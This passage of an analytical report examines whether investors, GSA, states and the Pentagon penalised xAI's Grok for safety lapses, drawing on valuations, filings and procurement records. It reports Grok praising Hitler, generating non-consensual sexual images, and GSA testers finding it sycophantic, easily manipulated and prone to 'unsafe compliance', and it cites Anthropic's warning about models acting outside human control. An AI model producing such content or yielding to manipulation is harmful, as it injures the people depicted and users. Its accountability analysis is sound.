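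One investor, Tesla, certainly signed after the scandal was public. On 16 January it agreed to put about $2 billion into the same round, on terms it described as consistent with those of the other investors. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and X had restricted its image tool. But Tesla, like SpaceX, which invested in July, is a Musk company, so its investment is a flawed test of independent opinion.

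The merger with SpaceX has the same flaw, since Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives the January valuation as $230 billion and the merger valuation as $250 billion. That could be a rise of nearly 9% in four weeks. But if the $230 billion didn't include the $20 billion of new money, adding it brings the January valuation to $250 billion, and there was no rise.

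Investors who stayed in did well at first. The merger valued each SpaceX share at about $527, or $105 after SpaceX split every share into five in May. At the listing price of $135, someone who had swapped xAI shares for SpaceX shares was up 28% in four months. Some or perhaps all of that gain came from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

Rivals' valuations give a rough idea of whether xAI's would have risen faster without the scandals. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about sixfold, from $61.5 billion to $380 billion, and OpenAI's more than doubled from $300 billion. The combined value of xAI and X roughly doubled from $113 billion, which was not far behind OpenAI's growth. Anthropic's sales were growing much faster than anyone else's, which is enough to explain why its valuation rose so much more than xAI's. If investors did mark xAI down for its lapses,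 the discount was too small to distinguish from differences of this size.

Lenders are more likely than shareholders to demand conditions, since they gain nothing extra if the company does brilliantly and can lose everything if it fails. In November 2026 Goldman Sachs arranged a $40 billion package, $32 billion of it in bonds, for SpaceX to lease Nvidia chips. *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the largest batch of bonds had to pay investors a premium and that, according to the Financial Times, lenders had tried to stop Musk from launching the chips into space. SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit, where a creditor could not repossess them, so the demand that became public would have protected the lenders' collateral. It is unclear whether the restriction survived in the final contract, but the lenders evidently felt able to ask for it.

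### Grok and Claude as risks to shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its risks. In its filing, SpaceX singles out Grok's "Spicy" mode for images and "Unhinged" mode for voice. It says these modes give users more flexibility but carry "heightened risks", including explicit material, imagery made without consent, and abusive or discriminatory content. It lists mostly commercial consequences: advertisers and users could leave, Apple or Google could remove SpaceX's apps from their stores, and regulators could act.

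Most of this describes things that might happen, but some have already happened. SpaceX disclosed investigations into whether people had used its AI products to make sexual images without consent or to sexualise children, along with lawsuits, some of which seek class-action status. It named a large inquiry that Ireland's data protection regulator opened in February 2026. It also disclosed that it had lost access to certain markets.

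By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a WIRED article from May 2026. Grok's share of that sum is unknown, but even the full amount would be about 0.2% of what SpaceX paid for xAI. The money is for legal losses, so it does not count towards the reputational penalty.

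Anthropic's filing, published in October 2026, goes much further. Its risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Associated Press). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the one in Meta's IPO filing.

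| | SpaceX on Grok | Anthropic on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm described | Explicit, abusive or misleading content | Models acting outside human control; misuse for cyberattacks or weapons |
| Source of the problem | Modes with fewer restrictions, and misuse | Misaligned models, misuse, and safety work that falls behind the technology |
| Effect on the business | Investigations, lawsuits, lost markets, removal from app stores | Regulation, lost reputation, damages too large to insure |

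The comparison doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than Grok. A long warning makes it harder for shareholders who later sue to argue that nobody told them about the risks. Anthropic also markets itself as the developer that takes these dangers seriously, so the warnings suit its brand. SpaceX's warnings are narrower, but they concern things Grok had already done.

Two of Anthropic's warnings bear on whether a developer with a bad record loses business. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry". If investors and customers react that way, a careless developer's mistakes also hurt careful developers, which then gain less from being careful. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's other warning, that its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military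 use might lead customers to delay purchases, give them up or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business customers would punish a safety lapse in the same ways, but here the cause is a developer's refusal to relax its limits.

Neither company wrote its filing for the people its models might hurt. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing offers little to anyone but investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The complaint fairly describes what the law requires, since a prospectus has to cover harm to third parties once that harm threatens shareholders.

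### What share prices show

The two best-known cases of a share price falling after an AI embarrassment both involve Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 8 February 2023 Reuters pointed out that Bard, Google's new chatbot, had made a factual error in an advertisement. Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.1%, so Alphabet's abnormal return (its return minus the market's) was about −6.6%.

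The wrong answer about a telescope was a signal about Google's competence, and it seemed to confirm that the company was behind in a race that threatened its search business. Microsoft had shown off a new version of Bing with OpenAI's technology the day before, and Google's presentation in Paris on the day of the fall disappointed people who were hoping for an answer to it. The error hurt nobody, and investors can't have thought that it would itself cost $100 billion. An accurate but dull advertisement might have cost Alphabet a good part of the same sum.

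A year later, Google's Gemini model produced historically absurd pictures, including Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people on 22 February 2024. Alphabet's shares barely moved for two days, then fell about 4.4% on Monday 26 February, when the S&P 500 fell 0.4%. This was closer to a safety lapse, since many people found the images offensive. But the fault came from a clumsy attempt to make the model's pictures more diverse, and many critics blamed Google for interfering too much, so a developer might have concluded from the fall that it should use fewer safeguards. The shares recovered within about three weeks, helped by a report that Apple might license Gemini.

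Both reactions were large because investors saw AI as a threat to the product that earned most of Alphabet's money. Grok has never been as important to SpaceX as that product was to Alphabet.

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's sexualised images. They accused SpaceX of misleading consumers about Grok's safety and asked for damages, penalties and court orders (Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, 2026). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). SpaceX's AI unit replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways round them.

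SpaceX's shares opened about 9.5% higher that morning. 品傳媒's *spacex 股票大漲逾9% 傑富瑞首評「買入」目標價210美元 看好星鏈高速成長* (2026), a Taiwanese report, explains that the investment bank Jefferies had just recommended them with a target price of $210, largely because of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The whole market was also rebounding, and Nasdaq futures were up 3.5% before trading began. Subtracting that 3.5% leaves a rise of about 6% on the day of the lawsuits.

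The suits didn't push the shares up. Investors may have learned of them only after the opening jump, and they were not much of a surprise, because several states had announced investigations in the preceding months. *SpaceX shares fall below IPO price amid AI compute concerns* (The News International, 2026) reported that the shares were below $135 again by Wednesday and attributed the fall to worries about AI computing and talk of a merger with Tesla. Some of that fall could have been a late response to the lawsuits, but the prices alone can't separate that effect from the other causes.

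The shares had also fallen below their listing price on the Friday before the suits, when Moadel blamed the chip financing and a general retreat from AI stocks. Anyone who looked up the price a week later and remembered only the lawsuits would have wrongly blamed them for the fall.

A lawsuit would probably have to cost SpaceX billions of dollars to visibly affect its share price. At that Friday's closing price of $127.79, the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall is about $15 billion. Virginia's consumer law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. If a court found 100,000 violations, the state could collect $250 million, or less than 0.02% of the company's value. SpaceX's shares rose 7.79% on 21 October and fell 9.14% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026). With swings that large,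 an event study of one company could miss even a $15 billion penalty.

### Shareholder votes

The closest thing to a public vote on xAI took place at Tesla. In November 2025, four months after the Hitler posts, Tesla's shareholders voted on a shareholder proposal that the company invest in xAI. The board made no recommendation. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with an unusually high 473 million abstentions. The proposal won 54% of the votes for or against, but Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, which lowered its support to 43%, so it failed. Tesla still invested $2 billion in xAI two months later.

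The vote is weak evidence of how investors view safety. A Tesla shareholder could object to the investment because Musk would be on both sides of the deal, or because a car company has better uses for $2 billion. Some opponents may have had Grok's behaviour in mind, but the ballot didn't record their reasons.

Shareholders have sometimes strongly supported proposals directly about AI. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple backed a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asking the company to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. That was a good result for a proposal that management opposed, though Apple was buying and building AI features more than competing to develop the most powerful models.

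This kind of pressure could not reach the leading specialist developers. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the annual-meeting seasons of spring 2025 and spring 2026, so a pension fund worried about their safety had no public meeting at which to raise its concerns. It could write to Alphabet or Meta, but the founders of both control most of the votes. Now that SpaceX is listed, a fund can at least buy its shares and ask questions. But Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies refuse proposals from small shareholders, and Musk can outvote large shareholders.

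### Do investors ignore safety?

xAI's record supports the view that investors do not punish safety lapses. During its worst scandal, the company raised more money than it had sought, and SpaceX then bought it at a valuation at least as high as in that funding round. In *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI*, Hinchliffe (2026) contrasted investors' enthusiasm with the harm to women, whom the undressing images were shutting out. Investors whose funds make a profit have no financial reason to take that harm into account.

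Investors care about safety indirectly, because lapses can lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost contracts. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls the danger of an AI model going rogue a "real investment risk". A failure could hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter rules, higher security costs or lost trust among business customers. Investors react to legal and political news when they think it is big enough. *SpaceX Declines 6%, Tesla Falls 5%* (Moadel, 2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell 6% in early trading on 4 November 2026, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The fall erased roughly $100 billion in market value. Much of the concern was about a possible merger with Tesla, so the fall doesn't measure how much investors expect AI regulation to cost, but it shows that they pay attention to regulators.

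The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If investors care only about harm that the company will have to pay for, they will overlook a scandal whenever they expect the bill to be small, and Grok's has been small next to the sums xAI was raising. On this view, their indifference in January 2026 reflected a fairly accurate forecast of how little courts and regulators would make the company pay in the following months. The same investors would presumably react to a ruling that cost SpaceX $50 billion or shut Grok out of Europe. They would then be adding little pressure of their own, mainly passing on in advance the pressure they expect from customers and the law.

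Investors can also press a company to be less cautious. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and "too safe", and investors might be upset. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some investors might pay less for its shares for that reason. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) gave its governance a fairly high provisional score of 8.0, but they were largely judging how clear it was who would control the company.

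Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave investors a more concrete reason to worry about a developer's principles. In June 2026, when the government was also restricting exports of Anthropic's newest models, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". An investor comparing Anthropic with SpaceX that summer could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's limits on military use threatened its sales more than Grok's images threatened SpaceX's.

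## Civilian government buyers

Civil servants have less freedom than investors to ignore the harm to Grok's victims, because purchasing rules require them to check a supplier before they sign a contract. But they also answer to politicians, who can tell them what to buy. Both pressures affected xAI in the summer of 2025, when the purchasing agency GSA dropped Grok from its main list of products and then put it back, apparently on the White House's instructions.

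### How an agency gets a model

Suppose the Department of Agriculture wants a chatbot to summarise public comments on a new rule. Running its own competition would take months, so the department will probably start with the *Multiple Award Schedule*, a set of contracts whose prices and terms GSA has already negotiated. Any agency can order from it, often through an online shop called GSA Advantage.

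A developer can sell to civilian agencies without its own Schedule contract, because resellers such as Carahsoft hold Schedule contracts and add other companies' software to them. xAI sold Grok to civilian agencies this way. Agencies usually order through a reseller even when GSA has agreed on a OneGov price with the developer.

Before staff can use the product, an official at the buying agency must accept the security risk by signing an *authority to operate*. A government-wide programme called FedRAMP first reviews cloud services once, so that agencies don't each have to start from nothing. *Buy SI*, a GSA guide for agencies, says every cloud provider must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.) These reviews mostly cover who can read the data and how hard the system is to break into, so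 a chatbot that praises Hitler could pass them.

In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform on which federal staff can try several developers' models. A GSA official told FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, that the agency would act as a "curator of sorts". Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, later argued in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) that USAi spares agencies months of authorisation work because GSA handles the purchasing and testing. Since September 2026 agencies have had to pay a platform fee plus usage costs, according to Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

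| Step | Who decides | What they mainly examine |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple Award Schedule | GSA's purchasing arm | The supplier, its prices and its terms |
| OneGov deal | GSA's leaders and the developer | The price and how long it lasts |
| Security authorisation | FedRAMP and the buying agency | Protection of data and systems |
| USAi | GSA's AI safety team and a safety board | How the model behaves |
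| Everyday use | The buying agency | Whether the model suits the task, and the risks of using it |

GSA's USAi team looks hardest at a model's answers, but an agency can bypass it by ordering from the Schedule.

### Rules that could keep a model out

A federal contracting officer has to find a supplier *responsible* before awarding it a contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, a responsible supplier has the money and skill to do the work and satisfactory records of contract performance and of integrity and business ethics. An officer can't reject a newcomer merely for having no contract record. An officer might have argued that xAI lacked the necessary controls, since its chatbot had praised Hitler less than two months after the company promised to improve them. But the test applies to companies rather than products, and the contract was with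 Carahsoft, which would normally have to vouch for its own suppliers.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, is strictest about *high-impact* uses, in which a model's output is a main basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety, such as refusing a disability benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to buy AI that they can use in line with M-25-21.

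In its *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*, a coalition led by the consumer organisation Public Citizen argued that the memoranda required "the complete removal of Grok" from its government-wide contract. That probably overstates what they require. The duty to stop falls on an agency that uses a model in particular ways, such as to decide people's benefits. Shortening emails with Grok isn't that kind of use, and a product's presence on a GSA price list doesn't mean that any agency is using it. An essay on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, relied instead on the wider policy framework and argued that agencies can't keep deploying a system whose risks are fundamentally incompatible with the government's standards.

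On 23 July 2025, 15 days after Grok's posts, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It is the rule that best fits the posts, although Trump was worried about a different kind of bias. The coalition's first letter, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI's Grok*, misnumbered the order as 14099, a 2023 order about COVID-19 vaccination, and Axios repeated the error in its report on the letter. The coalition used the right number afterwards.

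Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes giving priority to historical accuracy and objectivity. Grok's statements questioning how many Jews died in the Holocaust seem to fail the accuracy requirement, and its posts about Hitler were not neutral. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress on 10 September 2025 that models producing antisemitic content or Holocaust denial would break the requirements, according to Public Citizen's third letter. He also spoke of harsh repercussions for companies that broke them, but xAI faced none, as Lawfare pointed out.

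xAI could have answered that agencies would write their own instructions for Grok, but it hardly needed a defence, because the order leaves enforcement to OMB and the agencies. The administration would have had to enforce its own order against a product that it was about to promote.

### Off the list

GSA staff met representatives of xAI on 4 June 2025, without Musk, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Some of the staff already had doubts. One employee told Wired that they kept asking whether their superiors were sure, and that the reply was "we gotta have Grok", as The Independent recounted. A service agreement for Grok on Carahsoft's website contained a file with the phrase "GSA Approved 6.26.25", so GSA had apparently accepted the terms by 26 June despite these doubts.

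The posts of 8 July didn't immediately end the relationship. Two days later, FedScoop reported that GSA's programmers were discussing how to add Grok to a testing area and that, according to two sources, GSA had already approved Grok for its internal chatbot. The programmers' page disappeared from public view after FedScoop asked about it. GSA told FedScoop that it welcomed all American companies and models "who abide by our terms and conditions". On 14 July xAI announced Grok for Government, a set of products for agencies, and advertised that they could order it through the Schedule.

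By mid-August, GSA had signed OneGov deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 14 August it launched USAi without a model from xAI. Carahsoft's website by then no longer mentioned the federal contract and offered Grok only to state and local governments. Wired reported that GSA had planned to sign a similar deal with xAI, and that two sources believed it had dropped the plan because of Grok's antisemitic posts. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

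Two people's beliefs are thin evidence, and Musk's quarrel with Trump is another possible explanation. The two men fell out publicly on 5 June, and GSA still approved xAI's terms three weeks later. But Musk announced his America Party on 5 July, three days before the posts, so within a week a cautious official had two new reasons to avoid xAI. The posts seem the likelier cause, since some of the staff already distrusted Grok and the first round of the quarrel had not stopped the approval, but the second round may well have made it easier to say no.

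### Back on the list

In late August, Josh Gruenbaum, the commissioner of GSA's purchasing arm, ended the exclusion with an email that read, "Team: Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH." He wanted all the products "we had previously", meaning Grok 3 and Grok 4. Wired published the email, and by the morning of 29 August agencies could order both models on GSA Advantage, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. The words "go back" also show that Grok had been on the Schedule and had come off it, which GSA had left vague in August. It was off for at most 46 days if it was still listed when xAI advertised the listing on 14 July.

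It's unclear who at the White House gave the instruction or why they gave it then. No known change to Grok that month would explain it.

GSA's AI safety team analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from the agency's data scientists. They tried to reproduce the reported faults, tested for systemic bias and looked for the root cause. The chief data officer's office then determined that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official added that GSA was still monitoring the model and running safety benchmarks.

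This was real screening, and more than most buyers would have done, but it is hard to know how reassuring it was. If xAI was right that faulty instructions on X had produced the posts, a team testing the model without those instructions should have struggled to reproduce them. That failure would have been weak evidence that Grok was safe, because an agency could write bad instructions of its own. The official did not report whether the team had reproduced the posts. GSA also did not announce a pass mark, so outsiders could not judge how demanding the guidelines were.

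The tests may have come too late to influence the relisting. In early August Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, was still talking about evaluating the two models together and then asking the safety board whether they met its standards. GSA didn't describe the outcome until 25 September, almost four weeks after Grok returned to the Schedule. The team might have finished testing before Gruenbaum sent his email, but his instruction to relist Grok "ASAP" doesn't suggest that he was acting on test results.

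### A ten-dollar contract

On 25 September 2025, GSA and xAI announced a OneGov deal, about seven weeks after OpenAI's. An agency could use Grok 4 and a newer model, Grok 4 Fast, until March 2027 for $0.42. GSA called the 18-month term its longest for an AI product and said that xAI would provide engineers to help agencies use it. Grok 4 Fast had been out for less than a week, and the GSA official who described the testing mentioned only Grok 3 and Grok 4.

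If all 24 of the large departments and agencies that federal financial law treats as a group had signed up, xAI would have received:

24 agencies × $0.42 = $10.08

That is the revenue for the whole 18 months. One engineer costing $300,000 a year would have cost xAI $450,000 over the same period. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 per agency per year, which comes to $36 for 24 agencies over 18 months, so xAI's price was lower than theirs by $25.92 in all. Nobody could detect a penalty for a bad reputation in prices like these. (The 42 cents is probably a joke.)

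xAI was paying for access. Federal employees who learn to work with a model may want to keep it when the offer ends, and then the price can rise. If 100,000 of them eventually used a $20-a-month subscription, the developer would earn $24 million a year. OpenAI has already moved to the next stage. In September 2026 it replaced its expiring offer with a deal that lasts through 2028 and charges agencies for what they consume, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. GSA listed these offers in November 2026:

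| Product | Price | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage until January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage until December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI's Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | Federal agencies |
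| Perplexity's Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Anthropic and OpenAI can now charge for use, while xAI is still giving its product away. This difference may only be because xAI's original term was longer, since Google's nominal price hasn't expired either.

The cheap deal also didn't include everything an agency needs. GSA said agencies could upgrade to subscriptions that meet FedRAMP's standards and allow heavier use, so an agency with strict security officials might have had to pay more or wait before its staff could do much with Grok. Since August 2026, agencies have also been able to use Grok through Amazon's data centres for government customers.

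### On the Schedule but not on USAi

GSA was now selling Grok to every federal agency, but it did not add the model to USAi, its own platform. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* reports that after the deal, USAi's code still listed models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic but not xAI, because GSA was still testing Grok's safety.

Grok did badly in the testing. By early 2026 a GSA team that studies AI had sent top officials a report on its safety problems. The team wrote that the failures went beyond unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", as quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). This means Grok was too willing to do harmful things without added filters or protective instructions.

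GSA staff thought Grok was too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and their concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the agency, according to Futurism's summary of the Journal's report. Forst then warned White House officials about Grok's safety, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. His warning is more telling than another staff complaint because he was a political appointee with little to gain by annoying the president's staff.

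The report and GSA's September 2025 finding that Grok 4 met its guidelines could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a model may behave acceptably under careful instructions and badly without them. Microsoft had reached much the same view, so it required customers to use a filter. GSA had written suggested instructions telling government chatbots to stay neutral and never deceive users, but it did not announce any requirement that agencies buying Grok use them. The team may also have tested newer versions of Grok that behaved worse.

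Gruenbaum kept Grok on sale. He told the Journal that GSA rigorously evaluates leading models, had followed its established procedures, and would "keep it on schedule". GSA staff continued to keep Grok off USAi. In early 2026, however, someone told GSA officials to put xAI's logo on the platform, and for a time the site displayed the logo without offering Grok.

Grok still seems to be missing from USAi. In November 2026 GSA described the platform as connecting agencies to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and did not mention xAI. The list may be incomplete, but it would be strange to leave out a newly approved model from a company the White House had made a special effort to help.

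Grok's absence from USAi puts xAI at a disadvantage. An agency that wants Grok has to do the purchasing, testing and authorisation work that GSA does for models on USAi, and few will bother if Claude or Gemini can do the same job. Satter and Alper found more than 400 uses of AI with a named supplier in agencies' published records for 2025. Only three of those involve xAI or Grok, while 234 involve technology based on OpenAI's.

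Safety can't explain all of that gap. Agencies had been buying OpenAI's technology through Microsoft for years, while Grok became available to them under OneGov only in the last quarter of the year the records cover. Businesses, which had no White House instructions to resist, also avoided Grok. The records don't give agencies' reasons, so they are better evidence that being on a list does little for a vendor by itself than that federal staff were boycotting Grok.

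### Grok on the government's own websites

The White House has directed the public to Grok without waiting for agencies to choose it. In early 2026, realfood.gov, a federal nutrition site, was sending visitors to the chatbot. A statement to Government Executive (2026) described Grok as "an approved government tool" and mentioned that agencies could find various tools on USAi, though Grok wasn't available there. The White House and the two departments involved did not answer questions about why they had chosen Grok, what safeguards it had, or whether there was a contract.

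The National Design Studio, a White House team led by Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, built that site. It also built America.gov, a chatbot launched on 29 September 2026 that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), GSA runs America.gov, and Gebbia said that Gemini and Grok power it. GSA, whose staff had kept Grok away from federal employees, was therefore running a Grok-powered service for the public. It may have tested the America.gov version separately and been satisfied, and drawing answers from official pages should make the chatbot safer than Grok on X.

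On the first day, an Associated Press reporter asked the chatbot about the 2020 election, and it replied that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result. The site began refusing political questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. If somebody changed it because of that reply, the government reacted to an accurate but embarrassing answer within hours, whereas GSA had taken weeks to drop Grok over its comments about Hitler.

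### Three letters

Public Citizen and its allies wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, three times, each time after a new event. The letters had no visible effect.

In the first letter, on 28 August 2025, more than 30 organisations asked OMB to bar Grok from federal work. They listed Grok's earlier lapses and complained that xAI had published no safety tests. Grok was already back on Carahsoft's contract that week, and agencies could buy it the morning after the letter.

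After the OneGov deal, the coalition sent a second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), dated 29 October. The coalition asked OMB to suspend Grok, publish any test results, and explain how the contract was consistent with the president's order, according to Public Citizen's *Follow Up Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*. In February 2026, after the scandal over the undressing images, thirty groups sent a third letter asking for an investigation as well as a suspension. They pointed out, as Lawfare also did, that federal policy requires agencies to reassess an AI system that presents a serious risk instead of relying on an earlier approval.

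OMB does not appear to have replied publicly to any of them. In July 2026, Public Citizen's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) sought any final decision by OMB on whether Grok complied with the rules. The group had been asking for that decision since August 2025.

Vought had little reason to listen to the groups, because they had no contract to withhold and, as Axios observed, most of them oppose much of what Trump does. Their best point was that a government that says its AI must be neutral and accurate should be able to show that it checked. GSA's staff had checked, and that same winter they were reaching conclusions similar to the coalition's. When the Journal revealed this, the coalition's organiser said in Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that "political favoritism" could not replace independent testing.

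### States and foreign governments

American states buy AI separately from the federal government and depend less on the White House, so their purchases should be a better test of whether governments punish safety lapses. Some states have their own rules. California's 2024 guidelines require departments to assess the risks of a generative AI product before buying it, and bidders to disclose when they are offering one. Such rules give a purchasing officer a reason to ask about Grok's record, but they don't specify what would disqualify it.

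US states can bar an AI model quickly. Texas, New York and Virginia barred the Chinese model DeepSeek from government devices within about a month of the release of its best-known version in January 2025, because they were worried about where their own data would go. No state seems to have done the same to Grok, even though 35 attorneys general demanded answers about its images a year later. Chinese ownership is a simpler and less partisan reason to exclude a product than harm to people outside government. States may also have had no Grok to remove, since few public bodies anywhere were using it.

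Abroad, some governments bought Grok and others blocked it. In December 2025, five months after Grok's Hitler posts, El Salvador agreed with xAI to bring the chatbot to more than 5,000 state schools and over a million pupils. Schools are an especially risky place for a chatbot with this history. A month earlier, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, had announced plans to deploy Grok across the kingdom. Both governments had good relations with Musk or Trump, and the Saudi plan came with a large data-centre project, so Grok's record was at most one of several considerations.

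Turkey, Malaysia and Indonesia acted as regulators protecting their citizens, not as buyers. The Malaysian and Indonesian blocks of January 2026 did follow the pattern that a penalty for bad safety should, beginning because of the images and ending within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. But they affected individuals' access, and xAI is not known to have lost much government business as a result. A country that relies on regulation can ignore which companies its ministries buy from.

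### Screening and override

GSA's behaviour looks inconsistent because the people who tested Grok were not the people who could list it for purchase. The staff doubted the product in June 2025, probably used the July scandal to stop a deal, tested the model, and then kept it off USAi for more than a year. Gruenbaum and the White House controlled the Schedule and the OneGov deal, and they got what they wanted on both within weeks.

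The August 2025 email is the best-known evidence of an override, but the safety team may not yet have reached a verdict to override. The events of February 2026 are clearer evidence. By then GSA's own specialists had written a critical report and the head of the agency had reportedly taken their concerns to the White House, but Grok stayed on sale.

Older studies of defence fraud found that the Pentagon spared its most influential contractors, but didn't settle whether it depended on them or feared their influence. Dependence can't explain GSA's leniency, because agencies had several other models to choose from in August 2025 and hardly used Grok after it returned. Influence explains it better. Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration" when the deal was announced.

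The urgent email to relist the product, which gave no reasons, suggests that the White House was not weighing the product's safety. There are still reasonable arguments for what the political leaders did. Elected governments are supposed to direct civil servants, who can be too cautious about new technology. A fifth or sixth supplier also gives agencies more bargaining power over the others, and a listing allows agencies to buy a product without requiring them to. These arguments would have been easier to make if the government had acted openly, publishing GSA's test results and requiring a filter, as Microsoft had done.

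The two kinds of decision also give a developer different incentives. xAI presumably has to produce a model that GSA's testers will accept to get onto USAi, but it needed an ally in the White House to get back onto the Schedule. A company that can get listed through political support has less reason to work on passing GSA's tests, at least until it finds that agencies aren't using what they are allowed to buy.

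GSA has since given its staff stronger tools. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend a language model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. A seven-day deadline would have been too slow in July 2025, when xAI's faulty update caused its damage in 16 hours. The clause applies to existing contracts such as xAI's only if a contracting officer chooses to add it. It also gives the power to suspend a model to "the Government", so the staff who read the test results may again not be the ones who decide whether to suspend it.

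Grok's 42-cent offer ends in March 2027. Agencies that want to keep using Grok may then have to pay substantially more from their own budgets, and the White House will find it harder to make them do so than it was to change a list.

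## The Pentagon, Grok and Anthropic

GSA's customers mostly want help with paperwork. The Pentagon also wants models that can sort intelligence and support military operations, so it has more reason than most civilian agencies to care how a supplier's model behaves. In July 2025, it gave xAI and Anthropic the same kind of contract with the same maximum value. Less than eight months later, it had agreed to use Grok in classified systems and was removing Claude from them. Because both companies had the same buyer and the same kind of contract, comparing them makes it easier to see what the Pentagon was reacting to.

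### What the contracts were worth

The Pentagon made four of these deals, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Each company agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the military now runs on its classified networks.

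Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon commits money in stages as it orders work, and it can stop far short of the maximum. When it announced OpenAI's award, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of that maximum. Many of the released records are heavily redacted, and it remains unclear how much each company has received since.

If xAI also started with about $2 million, it could have earned as much in a year from some 560 subscribers on its most expensive plan, whereas matching the contract's ceiling would have taken 55,000. The contract may have been worth more to xAI as an endorsement, because a newcomer can cite the Pentagon as a customer to reassure a nervous bank.

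### How Grok got in

Government specialists had doubts about Grok well before it praised Hitler. The Pentagon's AI office reportedly turned xAI away while Joe Biden was president, and the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out its classified review in November 2024. xAI had opened its API only a month earlier, so the NSA was reviewing an early product, and later versions might have done better. But these officials reached their view by screening the model rather than in response to a scandal.

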